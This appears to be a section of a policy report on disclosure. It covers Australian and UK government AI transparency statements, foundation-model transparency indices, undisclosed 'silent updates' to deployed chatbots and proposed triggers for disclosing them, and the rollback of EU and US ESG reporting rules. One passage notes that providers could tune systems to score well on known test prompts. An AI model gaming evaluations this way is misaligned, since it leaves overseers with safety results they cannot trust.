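Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether agencies had published statements, whether an ordinary person could find them, and whether they were informative. In August 2025, they began with an official list of 221 federal bodies and matched 198 to websites. They searched for statements with Google and then on each body's site. They later compared the results with a list from the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, and ended up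 with 110 statements. One researcher read and coded all of them.

The Digital Transformation Agency both decides which bodies have to comply and reports on their compliance, which makes full compliance easy to report. It had 92 bodies on its list and considered all of them compliant, including the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014. The researchers identified another 30 bodies that might be covered but could not find statements from them. These included the Reserve Bank and the agency that runs disability insurance. The researchers also found 23 statements from bodies that weren't on the list.

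Of the 110 statements:

- 14 said that the body didn't use AI
- 5 left it unclear whether the body used AI
- 11 didn't say that the body had appointed an accountable official, and 7 more gave no details about theirs
- 14 didn't address human oversight, and half of these came from bodies that use AI
- 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard without adding anything substantive

A disclosure that repeats the standard's wording can look complete but give little information. The standard calls for agencies to disclose where the public may interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, "without human review". The Treasury replied that it does not use AI in such ways "without human intervention". That could mean that its AI never affects the public, or that it does and someone checks the result. Other agencies' disclosures were much more informative. IP Australia, which handles patents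 and trademarks, described a specific use in detail.

The study is limited because the 30 bodies are only potentially covered by the policy, a single coder made the judgments, and the results predate a new version of the policy that took effect in December 2025, although the new standard for statements is substantially the same as the old one. Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list that links to every statement and shows which bodies are bound and which publish voluntarily. A central list opened in March 2026, a month after their report. It should make statements easy to find, but it won't make vague statements more informative.

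### Revisions in the Australian statements

The Australian National University checks the statements daily and publishes every change, word by word. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline* shows 436 changes, including clear improvements.

Weatherall and colleagues criticized one regulator for writing that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could describe either present or future use. The Australian Communications and Media Authority's statement contained the same sentence, but the authority has since replaced it with a list of what staff "are currently using" generative AI for, including summarizing meetings and analyzing datasets. The Australian Law Reform Commission now names the three commercial tools it is testing and the tasks it allows. The Australian Office of Financial Management added a section on monitoring, where it admits that its ways of measuring performance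 are "basic".

The same revisions also removed some details. The communications authority used to identify its accountable official as the Chief Information and Digital Officer, but now says only that it has designated one. Austrade, the trade promotion agency, no longer names the two uses of AI it previously listed.

| Use | Earlier statement | Revised statement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A limited number of staff are testing it | All staff can use it |
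| Models that analyze trade data | They identify new export opportunities and markets | No longer mentioned by name |
| Monitoring of public channels and social media | Not mentioned | Tools with AI features help do this |

The revised statement gives more information about AI at Austrade overall, but an exporter can't tell from it whether the agency still uses the models to suggest markets. Austrade may have retired them, or it may now cover them in a general line about service delivery. The agency presumably knows which, because it now keeps an internal register of its AI uses. An American agency that retired the models would have had to mark them as retired in its next inventory.

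The tracker also recorded a change to the industry department's own disclosure after the government merged its ten guardrails into six practices. Until April 2026, DISR's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* said that the department "adheres to" the ten guardrails, although it had replaced them almost six months earlier. The statement now says that the department "aligns to" the six practices. The old text said the guardrails explained what organizations "must do", while the new text mentions only "practices". The revision changed no duty, but the department now claims less about its own conduct.

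### The UK's recording standard

The United Kingdom has moved toward a stronger requirement. In November 2021, it introduced what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe individual algorithmic tools. Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer section on matters such as data, risks and human oversight. The government tested the template with a few volunteers and revised it in January 2023. In February 2024, it announced that central government departments would have to use the template.

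The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. This is broader than the American "principal basis" test, since a tool that ranks applicants clearly influences the decision even if an official makes the final choice. However, the duty is government policy rather than law, and departments can withhold information on grounds such as national security.

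Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January, almost a year after the announcement. That was still several times as many as the volunteers had produced during the pilot, so the mandate got more systems onto the public record. But someone who finds nothing in the collection can't tell whether a department has no such tool, has an exemption or hasn't written the record yet.

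## What outsiders can learn about commercial models in use

Companies that sell AI models rarely have to publish records like the ones governments keep of their own systems. Outsiders learn about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini mostly from what the developers choose to reveal, so public information can increase or decrease while the rules stay the same. To find out whether it has decreased, researchers have to measure what companies disclose.

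### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose AI model.) The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies with public information. About a third of the indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another third cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and the rest cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its usage policy.

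*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) covered ten developers, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered fourteen using the same indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers thirteen and uses heavily revised indicators. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, agreed in 89 percent of cases and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

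| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who prepared the reports | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, in which companies wrote their own reports. They made new information public on about 17 indicators each, largely because the researchers had asked for it.

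The 17-point drop in 2025 drew more attention, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined that year. But most of the drop comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The four added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22 points. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to about 49. Mistral, which lost 37 points, and Meta, which lost 29, account for all of that fall. The other seven gained about two points on average because of increases at IBM and Writer.

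Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers made several indicators stricter. A company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities simply as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The researchers also prepared the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. Reports by the researchers scored about half as high as those by companies, partly because only a company can disclose unpublished information about itself.

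Companies seem less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. However, the scores of the six companies in all three editions rose by about seven points on average between 2023 and 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon rose sharply, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of the group to the bottom.

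### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Comparing individual answers avoids some of these problems. Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that disclosed less about their newer models.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | Nothing on size |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied the computing power | Nothing on the supplier |
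| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Amazon | How it labels new versions and gives customers time to switch | A general life-cycle stage for each model |

OpenAI also used to explain in some detail how reviewers and software enforced its usage policies, but its safety report on the o3 model says little about this. Disclosure about protecting models from theft has improved. Eight of the thirteen companies now disclose how they do this, whereas an earlier study found very little public information on the subject. Wan and colleagues don't total the gains and losses on the nine unchanged indicators, so it's unclear from these examples which were more common.

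Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, count both gains and losses, using 24 of the 2025 indicators. They cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and only models that anyone can download. They made 24 comparisons between one release and the next in ten model families. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. In total, the newer releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

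That is a decline, but of less than half an indicator per release. An indicator counts as lost when the newer model's documents don't contain the information or don't confirm that the older account still applies, even if the company never withdrew the old document. Totals can hide such losses. For example, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others.

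### Use and impact after release

For people who deal with a deployed system, how people use it and what harm it causes usually matter more than the size of its training data. In the 2025 Index, companies averaged 25 percent on the five indicators about usage and 29 percent on the seven about impact, such as which products contain the model and how many people use them. They averaged 69 percent on their usage policies. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model.

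IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, raise the average usage score considerably, and without them it is about 13 percent. Their scores may overstate how much they disclosed, because a company can get a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. Both companies told the researchers that they lacked usage data from their customers.

These scores can't show a decline, because most of the indicators on use and impact were new in 2025. More recent evidence suggests that disclosure has improved in some areas. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 sources about 13 organizations. It concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. Anthropic, for example, has published analyses of a million conversations and of the work tasks people give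 its models.

But Partnership on AI also found that the public doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies share information privately, as the EU code does with full model reports.

### Which system does a safety report describe?

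Even a thorough safety report from a company may not describe the system its readers are using. In addition to a model, a chatbot has a system prompt, filters that block certain requests or answers, and often search tools and software that routes each question to one of several models. The provider can change any of these after release.

In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could follow such changes. They define a silent update as one that materially affects users' experience but that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. (Zhu's silent revisions, by contrast, are edits to company policies.) They scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety reports. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

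| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety test results in figures | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of how existing models' behavior has changed | 3 of 9 |
| A full list of which dated version each general name refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
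| A way to match a model's response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 of 9 |

General names make models hard to trace because a name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Customers who asked for "deepseek-chat" received ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months. Chatbots are even harder to trace because none of the seven providers that run one discloses which dated version it uses.

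The nearest exception is Anthropic, which states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the version it released. But some of the report's figures on dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them is the one in the report.

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own service doesn't do. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting services, which run models for other businesses, on four questions of their own. Six scored three out of four and one scored two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which affects cost and can affect the model's answers.

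One person scored the providers, and the second author checked the evidence but didn't rescore them. A low score means that outsiders couldn't find or verify something; the company may still have tested its models. The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether the link between reports and products was ever better.

### A change to a filter

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in March and reports that it refused 97 of 100 requests for advice on extreme dieting. A school adopts the chatbot partly because of this result. In May, nurses complain that its filter blocks ordinary medical questions, so the company loosens the filter and rewrites the system prompt. The model and its name stay the same, but the chatbot now refuses only 85 of the 100 requests, so the March report no longer describes what the students are using.

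The change may have been sensible, since the nurses now get their answers. If the company had tightened the filter instead, the report would make the chatbot look riskier than it is. Either way, the school needs to know that the result is out of date, but the changelog may list only new models and prices.

A researcher who repeated the test would see the drop to 85 but couldn't tell whether the cause was the filter, the prompt, a newer model behind the same name or her own test setup. This uncertainty can begin with the developer's own safety report. OpenAI's report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated version produced them, although customers can request one, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

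The provider's terms may also discourage her from running the test. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms do so explicitly. The other five restrict the use of their models for competing products. A company could try to apply that restriction to a benchmark, but it doesn't plainly cover a university's safety test.

### Which changes the rules cover

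Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules apply mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the software around it. The rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", but don't specify how much a system's behavior must change to qualify.

| Change | Do present rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| A new frontier model | Yes: California requires a public report, and the EU code a report to the AI Office |
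| Further training of an existing model | Partly: EU guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, mainly for fine-tuning |
| A new filter, system prompt, search tool or routing rule | Unclear: it depends on whether the change counts as material |
| A newer model behind the same name | Partly: the new model may have its own report, but users may not know they have switched |
| A different filter or numerical precision at a hosting service | Mostly not, because the duties focus on the model |

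The EU code does cover the system prompt, but signatories report it to the AI Office, not to customers like the school.

Rules for particular uses may fill part of the gap. The AI Act's postponed high-risk requirements will apply to whole systems, and Colorado's new act will let a rejected applicant ask for the version number of the tool used in the decision. But the applicant won't necessarily be able to tell from that number that another company changed the model inside the tool.

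### Proposed triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague wording with three triggers, each with its own duty. They offer the thresholds only as illustrations.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
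| Component | A change to a part such as the filter, system prompt, search tool or routing | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The school's provider would have to disclose the new filter under the component trigger. If the fall from 97 to 85 refusals exceeded the capability threshold, the provider would also have to repeat its safety evaluation.

The three differ greatly in how much work they require. Logging a component takes little, because the provider already knows that it changed something. The capability trigger takes more than it first appears to, because a provider has to run at least a short test after every significant change to find out whether it must do the full evaluation. Large developers could automate this, but it would be a heavier burden for a small company that adapts someone else's model.

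Security is a reason to limit the detail in the log. A notice explaining which requests a filter now lets through would help people who want to misuse the system. The public log could give the date, the type of component and whether the safety results still apply, while a regulator receives the rest. A provider fixing a weakness might also need to finish the repair before announcing it. These concerns justify a short or delayed notice, but not leaving customers with an outdated report indefinitely.

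Frequent updates are a bigger problem. If a provider adjusts its routing several times a day and logs each adjustment, customers will struggle to find the changes that matter. A weekly summary of minor changes would help. The drift trigger could catch small changes that add up, as long as the provider always compares the current version with the one in the safety report. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a system could change a great deal without crossing the threshold.

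Providers could also tune their systems to do well on known test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking. Without it, outsiders would have trouble checking the disclosures.

Some of the necessary technology already exists. The hosting service Replicate gives every deployment an identifier calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a researcher can later confirm that she is using the same version she tested. A provider of closed models might not want to keep every old version running, but it could at least name the dated version in its safety report. That would take almost no effort and wouldn't require any agreement on thresholds.

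### Information lost and information never required

Only some of these gaps are evidence that disclosure obligations have weakened. If a company stops publishing something it was always free to withhold, the public loses information but no obligation has changed.

| Information | Did a rule or promise require it? | What happened | Erosion of an obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a provider considers its system exempt from the EU's high-risk rules | Yes, the 2024 AI Act | Legislators removed it from the public form | Yes |
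| Outside access to OpenAI's models at release | Yes, OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI made it discretionary | Yes |
| The size of AI21's training data | No public duty in 2024 | AI21 stopped publishing it | No |
| The exact version behind a safety report | No clear public duty | Most providers have not published it | No |
| How common serious harms are | No general public duty | Regulators receive some incident reports | No |

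Most of what outsiders can't learn about commercial models in use belongs in the last two rows. No earlier rule covered these gaps, so filling them would take new duties rather than a return to old wording.

New rules are also beginning to require some of the information that companies stopped disclosing voluntarily. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's mandatory summaries of training data to raise scores in future editions of the Index.

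The distinction has a weakness, however. As companies add filters, search tools and routing to their products, a report on the model alone covers less of what users encounter. The public can therefore learn less from the report even if the duty to publish it stays the same, and comparing old and new versions of the rule would not reveal this.

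## What happened to ESG reporting requirements

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting has gone through most of the stages that AI disclosure is going through now, from competing voluntary frameworks to mergers, compulsory rules and cuts. The main developments in its recent history are the EU's reporting standards, the merger that produced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), and a US climate rule that never took effect. A test called materiality was important in all three.

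### Materiality

Materiality is the test that lets a company omit information it judges unimportant. (It is unrelated to the "material changes" that Zhu counted in AI companies' frameworks.) What a company must report depends on whose interests the test considers. In US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in buying or selling a security. The ISSB's standards use a similar test. The EU uses "double materiality", under which a company also reports on matters where its activities significantly affect people or the environment, even if its own finances are not at risk.

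Suppose a dairy company's plant discharges wastewater into a river and kills the fish that a village downstream depends on. If the fines are trivial, investors have little reason to care, and a company that reports only to them can omit the discharge. Under double materiality, the company should report it.

In both systems, the company's managers apply the test first. A villager who finds nothing about the river in the report can't tell whether the water is clean, the managers judged the harm unimportant, or nobody checked.

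### The EU's standards

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to publish a yearly sustainability statement. EFRAG, a nonprofit that advises the European Commission, drafted the standards that specify the statement's contents. Each item in the standards, such as tonnes of emissions or a description of a policy, is called a "data point".

| Text | Data points | What a company could leave out |
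|---|---|---|
| EFRAG's first drafts, April 2022 | 2,161 | Information it could show was immaterial |
| EFRAG's final drafts, November 2022 | 1,144 | Immaterial topics, but not climate, general disclosures or some workforce data |
| Commission's act, July 2023 | About 1,100, of which about 800 were mandatory if material | Any immaterial topic, but not the general disclosures |
| Commission's act, July 2026 | A little over 300 | Immaterial information, which it generally must leave out |

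The standards shrank at every revision, though the totals are only roughly comparable because the counting methods differed. The totals also give a figure for tonnes of emissions the same weight as a sentence about company policy.

The change in July 2023 was less visible than the later cuts because the number of data points hardly changed. EFRAG had wanted every company to report on climate, but the Commission let companies omit the topic if they judged it immaterial and explained that conclusion in detail. For other topics, the explanation was optional. The Commission also made several disclosures voluntary, including plans for protecting biodiversity.

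In February 2025, before most of the companies had published a first statement, the Commission proposed a simplification package called Omnibus I. It reduced both the number of companies that report and the amount each one reports.

The 2022 directive covered large companies, generally those with more than 250 employees, and smaller listed companies. The revised directive, adopted in February 2026, covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission says in its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) that the revision removed around 80 percent of companies from the directive's scope. The true share is probably higher, because 80 percent was the European Commission's estimate for its original proposal, which had a lower revenue threshold.

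The Commission had expected the 2022 directive to cover about 50,000 companies, compared with about 11,700 under its much vaguer predecessor. If a fifth of the 50,000 remain, about 10,000 companies now have to report. That is fewer than before the 2022 directive, but each has to follow detailed standards that didn't exist then.

The EU delayed reporting for some companies before exempting them. In April 2025, it gave companies that had not started reporting two more years. A company with 600 employees, for example, would first have reported on 2025, but the delay moved this to 2027. The revised directive then exempted it before the extra time ran out, so it never had to report.

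Companies below the thresholds can use a new voluntary standard. A companion measure, described in XBRL's *Voluntary sustainability standard and value chain cap enter EU law*, limits how much information large companies can demand from smaller suppliers. The limit is reasonable, since small suppliers had complained of questionnaires from every customer, but large companies and the readers of their reports may know less about the companies' supply chains as a result.

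### From "not required" to "shall not"

EFRAG's proposed cuts to the standards grew after each round of advice. Mondaq's *EFRAG's Simplified ESRS* reports that the cut in mandatory data points rose from about 57 percent in the July 2025 draft to 61 percent in December. EFRAG also proposed eliminating every voluntary disclosure, which brought the total reduction to more than 70 percent, according to ESG Today's *European Commission Adopts Finalized Corporate Sustainability Reporting Standards*. A disclosure that the Commission made optional in 2023 could therefore be removed from the standards three years later.

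The European Commission made its own changes to EFRAG's text before adopting the standards on July 3, 2026. The most striking change concerns immaterial information, which EFRAG's text said a company "is not required to" report. The adopted text says a company "shall not" report it, except in certain defined circumstances. The memorandum that opens the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) explains this change.

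Companies that were allowed to omit information they judged immaterial are therefore now almost prohibited from including it. The Commission wants statements that are useful for decisions, and readers do lose time when a company reports everything to be safe. But the managers' judgment now decides what may appear in the statement, as well as what must. If the dairy company's managers wrongly judge the river immaterial, a cautious sustainability officer can no longer easily include it. The company can still publish the information elsewhere, where the standards and the outside reviewer don't apply.

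Other changes give managers more room in making that judgment:

- They can start from the company's overall business and generally needn't assess each impact separately.
- They have more discretion over whether to consider particular places, such as one river.
- They decide which pollutants are material after considering the company's activities and its industry.
- They can leave out information that could seriously harm the company's commercial position.

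The first of these saves the most work and may be the riskiest for readers. A group with forty dairies could conclude from the top down that water pollution is a minor issue across its business, without looking closely at the plant above the village.

The European Commission also delayed or narrowed some disclosures. Companies no longer have to give figures on secondary microplastics, which form when larger plastics break down, because the Commission considered this infeasible or disproportionate. They need to report incidents of discrimination and human rights abuse only once these are substantiated. Asset managers can leave out investments they manage on a client's behalf. Companies also have one more year before they must estimate the future financial effects of sustainability risks, according to *European Commission adopts delegated Acts on the simplified ESRS* (2026) from WPK, the German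 chamber of auditors.

A few changes strengthen disclosure. A company must now disclose if the targets in its climate plan are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The revised standards also put more emphasis on numbers than on narrative, which should make statements easier to compare. EFRAG is preparing digital tags for the revised standards so software can extract the same figure from thousands of reports.

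An outside reviewer must check each sustainability statement, but only to the level of "limited assurance", which involves less testing than an audit of financial accounts. Omnibus I removed the option of requiring fuller checks later, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

The revised standards entered into force on November 10, 2026 and apply to financial years starting in 2027 (XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*). Companies can choose to use them for 2026. The EU is also cutting related rules. On November 19, negotiators agreed to simplify disclosures about sustainable investment products (European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026)).

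This retreat was unusually well documented. EFRAG gave the Commission a log of amendments, a table comparing the old and new texts and a paper explaining its reasoning. The Commission then listed its main departures from EFRAG's advice and quoted the change from "is not required to" to "shall not". Belgium's institute of auditors, IBR-IRE, separately compared the Commission's text with EFRAG's in *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG*, which covers changes that matter in practice. By Zhu's test, the Commission announced the most important changes and their direction. The EU's legislators explained far less in the AI package and didn't identify the fields they were removing from the registration form. The ESG requirements were still weakened, but the documentation let investors, campaigners and companies argue about the actual wording before it became law.

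### The merger that produced the ISSB

While the EU was writing its own standards, several voluntary frameworks merged into one. Before the merger, companies could use any combination of them. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) had published measures for 77 industries. The Integrated Reporting Framework explained how to connect a company's finances with its people, resources and reputation. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) focused on environmental information in annual reports. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by the world's financial regulators in 2015, made eleven recommendations on climate risk.

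The bodies behind SASB and the Integrated Reporting Framework merged in 2021. That November, at the Glasgow climate summit, the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules used in most of the world, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The foundation absorbed the merged organization and the CDSB in 2022. In June 2023, the ISSB published its first two standards, IFRS S1 on sustainability risks and opportunities in general and IFRS S2 on climate. The TCFD disbanded later that year.

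| Earlier framework | What became of it |
|---|---|
| TCFD | Its four headings (governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets) structure both standards, and S2 turns its recommendations into requirements |
| SASB | Companies must consider its industry measures but needn't use them |
| CDSB | Companies may consult its guidance on water and biodiversity |
| Integrated Reporting Framework | It remains available as a separate, voluntary guide |

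The TCFD's material gained the most force. Its recommendation to describe the board's oversight of climate risk became a requirement. The TCFD had asked for emissions from suppliers and customers "if appropriate", while S2 requires them where they are material, after a one-year grace period. S2 is weaker on emissions from an organization's own operations and purchased energy. The TCFD had eventually advised every organization to publish these whether or not they were material, but S2 requires them only where they are material.

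The ISSB first proposed to make SASB's climate measures for each industry mandatory, but then published them as guidance that companies must consider. The guidance resembles the optional controls in ISO/IEC 42001, and the reasoning is similar: a detailed measure that suits one company may be useless to another.

The ISSB standards don't bind a company until a government adopts them. S&P Global (2026) counted 21 jurisdictions that had adopted them by January 1, 2026, and its next update counted 28 as of April 22. *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (S&P Global, 2026) put the number at 35 by July 22, with 11 more planning to follow.

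These counts include voluntary adoption, and "adopted" can mean very different things. ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* gives an earlier count of 36 jurisdictions that were using the standards or taking steps toward them, including 17 that had finalized their approach. IPE, covering a similar update, counted only 14 that had made binding decisions to adopt both standards. Reporting became mandatory in Chile in January 2026. Canada has issued its own version, but IAS Plus' *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* lists its mandatory start date as "unknown".

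Brazil had made reporting mandatory from January 2026, with first reports due in 2027. In June, its securities regulator switched to "comply or explain", so a listed company can now decline to use the standards if it gives a reason. South Korea, by contrast, widened its requirement in July. Reporting will start in 2028 with listed companies that have assets of at least 10 trillion won, down from 30 trillion in the earlier plan. The Korean regulator argued that energy prices had made climate and energy risks more important to the economy. S&P Global also reports that New Zealand proposes to replace its own climate standard with one based on S2, but not to make it mandatory until 2033.

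The ISSB has loosened its text a little. In December 2025, it amended S2 to reduce the cost of reporting some emissions, mainly those that banks and insurers count through their customers. It has also decided to put its new requirements on nature into a "practice statement". The new requirements would go beyond S1 in places, for example by having companies test how well they would withstand nature-related risks. But a company could ignore the statement and still claim to follow the ISSB standards, unless its government made the statement mandatory.

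The merged standards, issued by the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), are written for investors. The merger didn't shut the public out, because the four frameworks it absorbed were also written mainly for investors and lenders. The main framework for a wider audience, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), remained separate. GRI's standards cover companies' effects on the economy, the environment and people, and GRI is now working with the ISSB on shared disclosures. Communities affected by a company's operations would lose information if a government made the ISSB standards compulsory and companies then stopped producing GRI reports, which remain voluntary in most places.

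Of the three histories, ESG reporting best supports the view that consolidation turns loose promises into firm duties. First the ISSB changed "should" to "shall", and then governments decided whether companies had to comply. AI standards have reached the first stage in places, but no AI body has anything like the IFRS Foundation's existing relationship with securities regulators. IOSCO, the regulators' international organization, endorsed S1 and S2 within weeks of publication.

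### The US climate rule

The SEC's climate rule, proposed in March 2022, would have required listed companies to report their climate risks, how they managed them, the cost of severe weather and their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from what a company owns or controls, Scope 2 mostly from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. For the dairy company, emissions from the cows are mostly Scope 3, because the cows belong to the farmers who supply the milk.

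| Subject | 2022 proposal | 2024 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | Every listed company | Larger listed companies, if material |
| Scope 3 | If material, or if covered by the company's own target; smaller companies exempt | Dropped |
| Climate risks | Detailed description | Description of material risks |
| Outside checks on emissions | Larger companies | Larger companies, with more time |

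The Scope 3 requirements drew some of the strongest objections because listed companies would have had to get emissions figures from unlisted suppliers, including farms. The U.S. Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy urged the SEC in 2022 to reconsider their breadth, according to the office's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* calls the final text "significantly watered down".

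A materiality standard now applied to much of the rule, but companies would have had to disclose any board oversight of climate risks whether or not those risks were material. The Harvard EELP's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as obtaining "comparable, decision-useful information".

The SEC's commissioners approved the final climate reporting rule three to two on March 6, 2024. Opponents sued, and on April 4 the SEC suspended the rule until the courts decided. After the change of administration, the commissioners voted in March 2025 to stop defending it. The SEC then asked the court to rule anyway, which would have spared it from repealing the rule itself. The court refused in September, writing that "it is the agency's responsibility" to decide whether to rescind, change or defend its own rules, as quoted in ESG Today's *SEC Moves to Repeal Climate Reporting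 Rules*.

On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole climate disclosure rule. The comment period ended on August 3. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) expected a final vote later in the year, but the SEC had announced none by early December. The rule therefore formally remains, but it is suspended, the SEC no longer defends it, and no company has ever filed a report under it.

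The SEC gives legal and policy reasons for rescinding its climate disclosure rules. It argues that Congress never gave it the power to write them, and that they are bad policy even if lawful because companies must already disclose material risks of every kind. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) also says that existing rules will still cover material climate matters. For example, a dairy company would have to tell investors about a drought that threatens its milk supply. But each company would decide how to describe the risk, so two dairies facing the same drought could give accounts that investors can't compare.

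The SEC also makes a good argument that the materiality qualifier in the 2024 rule would not have saved companies much money. The rule required emissions figures only if they were material, but to find out, a company would first have had to choose a method, set boundaries and calculate its emissions, which is most of the work. A company with immaterial emissions would then have avoided only publishing the figures, and readers would have received less information. The EU has tried to solve this problem by letting companies reach a conclusion about materiality without assessing every item, which saves money but leaves less evidence for the conclusion.

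States may fill some of the gap. California requires large companies that do business there to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and moved the first deadline from August 10 to November 10, 2026. Scope 3 reporting follows in 2027, which would restore for many companies the item the SEC dropped. A court order has paused a second California law, on climate-related financial risk. Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists New York, New Jersey, Illinois, Colorado and Washington among the states considering laws like California's emissions law.

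### Savings in money, losses in words

EFRAG calculated that its revised standards would cut companies' reporting costs by an average of 34 percent, or €3.7 billion from 2027 to 2031. The savings rise to about €4.7 billion if the effects on suppliers and other business partners are included. These figures are for EFRAG's draft, and the Commission adopted a somewhat more lenient text.

Removing 61 percent of the mandatory data points saves only about a third of the cost. Either EFRAG mostly removed cheap items, or much of the cost, such as running the data systems and paying the outside reviewer, doesn't depend on the number of items. In both cases, cutting further would save less for each item that readers lose.

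The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years. Because the rule never took effect, this is future spending that companies would avoid. The SEC assumes that companies have spent nothing on preparing, and it applies the same saving to every company of a given type. A company that has to calculate its emissions for California anyway would save less.

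Neither EFRAG nor the SEC put a figure on any loss to the people who use the disclosures. EFRAG assessed the benefits to users mainly in words because they are hard to quantify, and concluded that the revision would not significantly affect those benefits. The SEC found it "not practicable" to monetize the costs of rescission and asked the public for data. It acknowledges that investors who use climate information would get less standardized disclosures, and that some might demand a higher return from companies because they are less certain about the risks.

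The imbalance matters because a number is easier to cite than a paragraph. The SEC's proposal gives a figure of $4.9 billion on one side and no figure on the other, but the missing figure doesn't mean the value is zero. The European Commission's proposal to stop registering exempt AI systems had the same imbalance, because nobody could put a monetary value on a regulator's chance of noticing a false claim.

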